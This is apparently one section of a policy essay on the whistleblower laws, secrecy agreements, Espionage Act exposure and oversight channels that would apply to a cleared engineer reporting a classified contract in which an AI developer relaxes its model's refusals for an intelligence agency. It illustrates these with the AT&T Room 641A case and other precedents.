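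Cohn, in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'*, describes what Klein found at AT&T. Fibre-optic cables ran down to a cabinet on the sixth floor, which made a second copy of all the traffic they carried. One copy continued to its destination, and the other went into Room 641A, which only workers with NSA clearances could enter. Klein could not go in, but he had AT&T's wiring documents and knew the colleague who had access.

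Klein retired in 2004, so AT&T could no longer dismiss him. He came forward after The New York Times revealed in December 2005 that President George W. Bush had let the NSA monitor some communications without warrants. On 20 January 2006 he rang EFF's doorbell and offered its lawyers his documents. He also took them to the Los Angeles Times, whose editor, Dean Baquet, dropped the story after talking to the heads of the NSA and national intelligence. Baquet said that government pressure had played no role and that the paper could not work out what the technical documents showed. The New York Times ran the story in April. Klein said he had also tried the office of Dianne Feinstein, a senator on the intelligence committee, without success.

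Klein's lack of a clearance gave him some protection, because he had broken no promise to the government and AT&T's papers carried no classification markings. But when EFF filed the papers in court under seal, a Justice Department lawyer warned Cohn that information can be classified without being marked, that only the government could tell whether it was, and that EFF might be breaking the law just by having it. EFF had to send the government a copy through a secure fax machine in a federal building, one page at a time. The government never prosecuted Klein. EFF's *Technician Describes Secret NSA Room at AT&T Facility* (2006) records that part of his statement became public that May.

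Klein's lack of a clearance also weakened his evidence. EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* summarises his testimony and that of J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the federal telecommunications regulator, and concludes that the equipment in the room was well suited to mass surveillance. But in 2019, in a later lawsuit against the NSA, a federal judge ruled that Klein could "only speculate" about what happened inside, according to the online article *Room 641A*. An AI engineer without a clearance might face the same difficulty after building a version of a model with fewer refusals and seeing it sent to an agency's classified network. The engineer could describe the model, but not what the agency had asked for or did with it.

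The trade secret immunity that Congress passed in 2016 would probably protect Klein today for giving AT&T's papers to lawyers in confidence and filing them under seal, but not for giving them to newspapers.

### Hepting v. AT&T and the 2008 immunity

EFF sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers on 31 January 2006, in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The government asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss the case under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would harm national security. Walker refused in July, reasoning that the surveillance was hardly a secret any more. He relied on public statements by officials and AT&T, not on Klein's documents.

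Official statements still matter more than leaks for people with clearances, because a leak does not declassify anything. If the filter clause in Google's Pentagon contract is classified, a cleared employee who confirmed The Information's report of it could be committing a crime, even though anyone can read the report.

Congress ended the case before an appeals court could rule on the privilege. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 required judges to dismiss such lawsuits if the US attorney general certified one of several grounds, such as that the company had a court order, that it had a written assurance that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president, or that it had not helped at all. The judge could check only whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, and could not reveal which ground applied if the attorney general said this would harm national security.

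Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. No court ever decided whether AT&T's arrangement had been legal.

Supporters of the immunity argued that the companies had trusted official assurances after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that they would hesitate to help in the next emergency if customers could sue them for it. That argument is fair for a company that received a written assurance. But Congress gave no similar protection to the people who exposed the surveillance. Klein, who had lobbied against the immunity in Washington in 2007, would have had no such defence if AT&T had sued him over its documents.

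### The government's secrecy agreement

Before an engineer can read Agreement C, the government must grant a clearance and the engineer must sign a secrecy agreement, Standard Form 312. The duty of secrecy generally lasts for life. It covers conversations and unmarked information as well as marked documents, and the government can sue to block a publication or take the profits from it. A second agreement, Form 4414, covers the most sensitive intelligence and requires signers to submit related writing for review before they publish it. Unlike Meta's severance agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, neither form forbids criticism.

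Congress bars agencies from spending money to enforce a secrecy agreement with a government employee unless the agreement contains a clause preserving the right to report to Congress and inspectors general. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found the clause in both standard forms but not in the agreements the NSA had written. Four of the five such agreements that the evaluation identified did not mention whistleblowers, and the NSA could not produce a full list of its agreements. The inspector general began looking into the agreements after an inquiry from Senator Chuck Grassley. The NSA agreed to correct the agreements it had written.

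People keep their rights even if an agreement omits the whistleblower clause, but those who never see the clause may not know they have them. Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is considering one standard agreement for employees across the government, which would make the wording of its whistleblower clause very important.

Staff at AI companies may get a weaker clause than government employees. The same law lets agencies tailor agreements for outsiders who work on intelligence, as long as the agreements still allow disclosures to Congress or authorised officials that are essential to reporting a "substantial violation of law". That wording would not protect an engineer who thinks Agreement C is lawful but dangerous.

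### The Espionage Act

An engineer who breaks the agreement can also face prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917. Its main provision on leaks, 18 U.S.C. 793, makes it a crime to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it. For spoken information, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison.

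Congress passed the Act decades before the modern classification system existed, so a classification stamp alone is not enough to decide a case. Courts have required prosecutors to show that the government closely held the information and that its release could do damage. The engineer could argue that an adversary would gain little from learning that a developer must relax its filters on request. But officials would testify that the disclosure was harmful, and the engineer would risk prison if the jury believed them.

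The Act has no public-interest defence, and judges have generally stopped defendants from telling juries that they meant to inform the public. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent a news site a single report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems. In 2018 she received a sentence of five years and three months.

Using official channels first doesn't excuse a later leak. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA employee, took his concerns about a wasteful surveillance programme to inspectors general and congressional investigators before he talked to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. They dropped those charges the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then he had lost his career at the agency.

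### Which law protects a contractor

The engineer's protection against retaliation depends on which agency signed the contract. Staff on most Pentagon contracts have the ordinary contractor protections in 10 U.S.C. 4701. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, covers contractors of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and a few other intelligence bodies. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013 while working for a contractor, said that official channels offered people like him no protection. Contractors could already use the complaint procedure at the time, but Congress did not specifically protect them from reprisals until 2018 (DeVine, 2024, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*).

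Section 3234 in the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, protects a "lawful disclosure" of much the same kinds of wrongdoing and danger as section 4701. It is broader in one respect, because it also covers mismanagement that isn't gross. If the NSA had a developer remove a filter without testing the result, an engineer might reasonably call that mismanagement even if no law was broken.

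The list of recipients is shorter, however. It includes the Director of National Intelligence, the relevant inspectors general, the intelligence committees and their members, heads of agencies, and supervisors. It leaves out every other member of Congress, including those on the armed services committees, and the Justice Department. The president is responsible for enforcing the section, and the engineer has no right to sue under it.

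It can be hard to tell which law applies. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* quotes OpenAI's March 2026 statement that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services. If that is still true, section 3234 probably does not cover staff working on OpenAI's main Pentagon contract. Poulson also found a $3.5 million Cyber Command contract for training on OpenAI's platform. Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking operations, isn't on the section's list, although the same officer has usually led both it and the NSA.

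Choosing the wrong procedure can end a complaint. In one recent case, someone accused a defence contractor of using top-secret information to make products that it sold to foreign armies. According to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the complainant could not use the special procedure for intelligence staff to take the complaint to Congress, because their employer did not qualify. The inspector general instead referred the allegation to the Pentagon's watchdog and two law enforcement agencies.

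### The "urgent concern" procedure

That special procedure is for intelligence employees and contractors who want to tell Congress about an "urgent concern". The term covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, deficiency, or violation of a law or executive order in an intelligence activity. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy, which is how an agency would describe an objection to loosened refusals.

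The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint appears credible. If it is urgent and credible, the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence must send it to the intelligence committees within another seven days. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee may still contact the committees, but must first give notice and follow the director's instructions for protecting the secrets. DeVine notes that no court can review how officials handle the complaint.

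A dispute that became public in 2026 shows how those instructions can delay a complaint. In May 2025 an intelligence employee completed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. It alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and failed to report a possible crime. In June the inspector general found that the allegations would be urgent if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. The employee chose to go to Congress anyway and asked for instructions.

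Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reports that the inspector general asked Gabbard's office at least monthly for instructions on sharing the complaint with Congress. Eight senior members of Congress saw it in February 2026, about eight months after the first request. They could not keep a copy or take notes, and the employee's lawyers were still waiting for instructions on briefing the full committees, according to a letter from the lawyers, who work at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid (2026). The Associated Press (2026), in *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*, reports that Gabbard's general counsel warned one of the lawyers that he and his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material at a briefing.

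Gabbard had a reasonable answer on the deadline. Martina, in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*, quotes her saying the 21-day limit applies only to complaints that are both urgent and apparently credible. Gabbard also said nobody told her until December that she needed to issue instructions. The allegation about the restricted report may have been weak, since the inspector general soon found it did not appear credible. But the law sets no deadline for the instructions, so an official can delay a complaint about their own conduct by not answering.

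Few complaints reach Congress. The Intelligence Community Inspector General received seven between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none to Congress. Three were not urgent, two came from people not entitled to use the procedure, one person withdrew theirs, and one case was still open. Many of the rejections may have been justified (one complaint was about the handling of an individual discrimination case), so the numbers don't prove that the office blocks valid complaints.

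### Losing a clearance

An agency can also punish a cleared engineer by revoking their clearance, without asking the company to dismiss them. The engineer then loses access to the project and to any evidence about it. A large AI developer could offer the engineer other work, but a small company whose only customer is the NSA might have none to offer.

Courts barely review decisions to deny or revoke security clearances. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine facility after the Navy denied him a clearance, largely because of old criminal convictions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but not whether its judgement about him was sound. Egan was not a whistleblower, but lower courts have applied the ruling to people who say an agency revoked their clearance because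 of what they reported.

Congress has since banned retaliatory revocations, but it left appeals mostly to the executive branch. A contractor normally has 90 days to appeal to the agency. The agency wins if it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the report, a much easier standard to meet than the "clear and convincing" standard SB 53 requires employers to meet. A contractor who loses can ask for a panel led by the Intelligence Community Inspector General, but the agency doesn't have to accept the panel's recommendation.

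At the end of March 2026 the inspector general was still evaluating 28 requests for such panels, having closed three in the previous six months. At that rate the office would need more than four years to clear the backlog. In the same six months it also finished six investigations into alleged reprisals and partly substantiated one.

### Reporting Agreement C

Suppose the NSA has signed Agreement C, and a cleared engineer at the developer believes the agency is using the loosened model to search Americans' messages illegally. The engineer can ask a lawyer for general advice without describing the contract. To share any details, the engineer needs a lawyer with a clearance and the agency's permission, so the agency may learn that somebody is worried before anyone has made a complaint.

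The engineer could start with a manager who is cleared for the same contract. Section 3234 protects that report even if the manager took part in the activity, as long as the engineer reasonably believes the activity was mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a danger to the public. At this stage, the complaint will probably reach only the people who made the deal. If they reply that the NSA's lawyers have approved everything, nobody outside the project will hear about the complaint.

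An inspector general is a better choice, because the office can demand records from the agency and must keep the engineer's identity confidential unless disclosure is unavoidable. The engineer should use a classified phone line or computer system, since sending an ordinary email describing the contract could be a crime. A small group of investigators would then know about the contract, but they might find no violation or decide that the engineer was only disagreeing with policy.

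If the inspector general finds the complaint urgent and credible, it goes to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The engineer can also tell a member of either committee that they filed a complaint, and when, but not what it contains. The member then has a reason to ask for the complaint if it doesn't arrive.

A few dozen legislators and aides might eventually read about Agreement C, or only eight legislators if the material is sensitive enough. They could question the NSA, cut its budget or change the law, but they could not simply tell the public. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their colleagues can punish them for revealing secrets. The Senate has a procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection but has hardly ever tried to use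 it. The developer's other customers might therefore never hear of the agreement, even if every official followed the law.

If the Pentagon had signed the contract through an office outside the intelligence agencies, as it apparently did with Google, the engineer would go to the Pentagon's inspector general and rely on section 4701. That section lists any member of Congress as a recipient but does not entitle every member to see all classified information, so the engineer would still need official guidance before describing the terms.

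If the engineer has seen no illegal searches and only thinks the clause is unwise, the complaint would not be an urgent concern, and neither contractor law would clearly protect it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect an unauthorised disclosure, since it covers only a "lawful act", and EU law leaves national secrecy rules in place. The engineer could argue against the clause inside the company, ask to leave the project, or resign, but could not explain the reason to anyone who lacks the right clearance.

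### Classifying information to hide embarrassment

The engineer might also object to the secrecy itself. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. If the NSA classified Agreement C because the developer feared a boycott, it broke the order. A violation of an executive order can be an urgent concern, so the engineer could in principle report the classification even if the contract was lawful.

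Proving the motive is difficult because an agency can nearly always give another reason for classifying the terms, such as that they would show an adversary what the model can do. Information that meets the normal test can stay classified even if it is also embarrassing.

People with lawful access to classified information may challenge its classification without punishment. The agency decides first, and the person can then appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. Outsiders can ask for the contract under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses, as The Intercept did to obtain OpenAI's Pentagon paperwork. A judge can check whether the government classified the withheld text properly, but judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security.

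Officials who deliberately misuse classification can face a reprimand or dismissal, but this almost never happens. In 2011 J. William Leonard, who had run the office that oversees the classification system, filed a complaint over a document that prosecutors had used against Drake. Leonard thought it contained nothing worth classifying, but nobody was punished. Congress also requires the Intelligence Community Inspector General to check every two years whether the Director of National Intelligence's office classifies its reports accurately. The inspector general had finished the latest review by March 2026, and its details are classified.

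### The case for the limits

The government defends these rules partly by pointing to how many people know secrets. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's remit covers about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel. If each of them could publish whatever they sincerely thought the public should know, one mistaken person could expose an informant or a surveillance method that had taken years to build. An engineer who sees only the filter clause may not know what the agency uses it for, or what harm its disclosure would do. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees can investigate without that risk.

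Critics accept that some secrets are necessary but say the government classifies far too much. The Pentagon partly agrees. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo attributing "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures. Critics also point out that the official channels depend on the people under suspicion, as in the wait for Gabbard's instructions. DeVine adds that employees who distrust the channels may keep quiet or go outside them. Faster and more independent channels could therefore protect secrets as well as whistleblowers.

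Congress could partly address this criticism by requiring agencies to announce that a developer has agreed to change a model's refusals, while keeping secret which requests are affected. A public-interest defence in the Espionage Act would be riskier for employees, because they would have to publish before knowing whether a jury would accept the defence.

### Cleared outside reviewers

Another option is to let trusted outsiders read the contracts. If the government adopted Forethought's proposal to show legislators and outside experts the unredacted model spec for military AI, several people who had not negotiated Agreement C would know how it changed the model, without an engineer having to risk a career to tell them.

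Since 2015, the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on a group of outside lawyers, eligible for security clearances, to argue for privacy and civil liberties in secret cases. Similar reviewers could examine AI contracts and report to the intelligence committees when a clause contradicted what a developer had told the public. A developer might welcome them because it could tell worried staff that someone independent had read the contract.

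The reviewers' independence would depend on their access to secrets. The executive branch grants clearances, and under *Egan* it could withdraw an inconvenient reviewer's clearance with little interference from the courts. It can also remove reviewers. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with too few members to do its main work. However, the Supreme Court said in *Egan* that courts traditionally hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore try to guarantee the reviewers' access by law and let them go to court if an agency cut them off.
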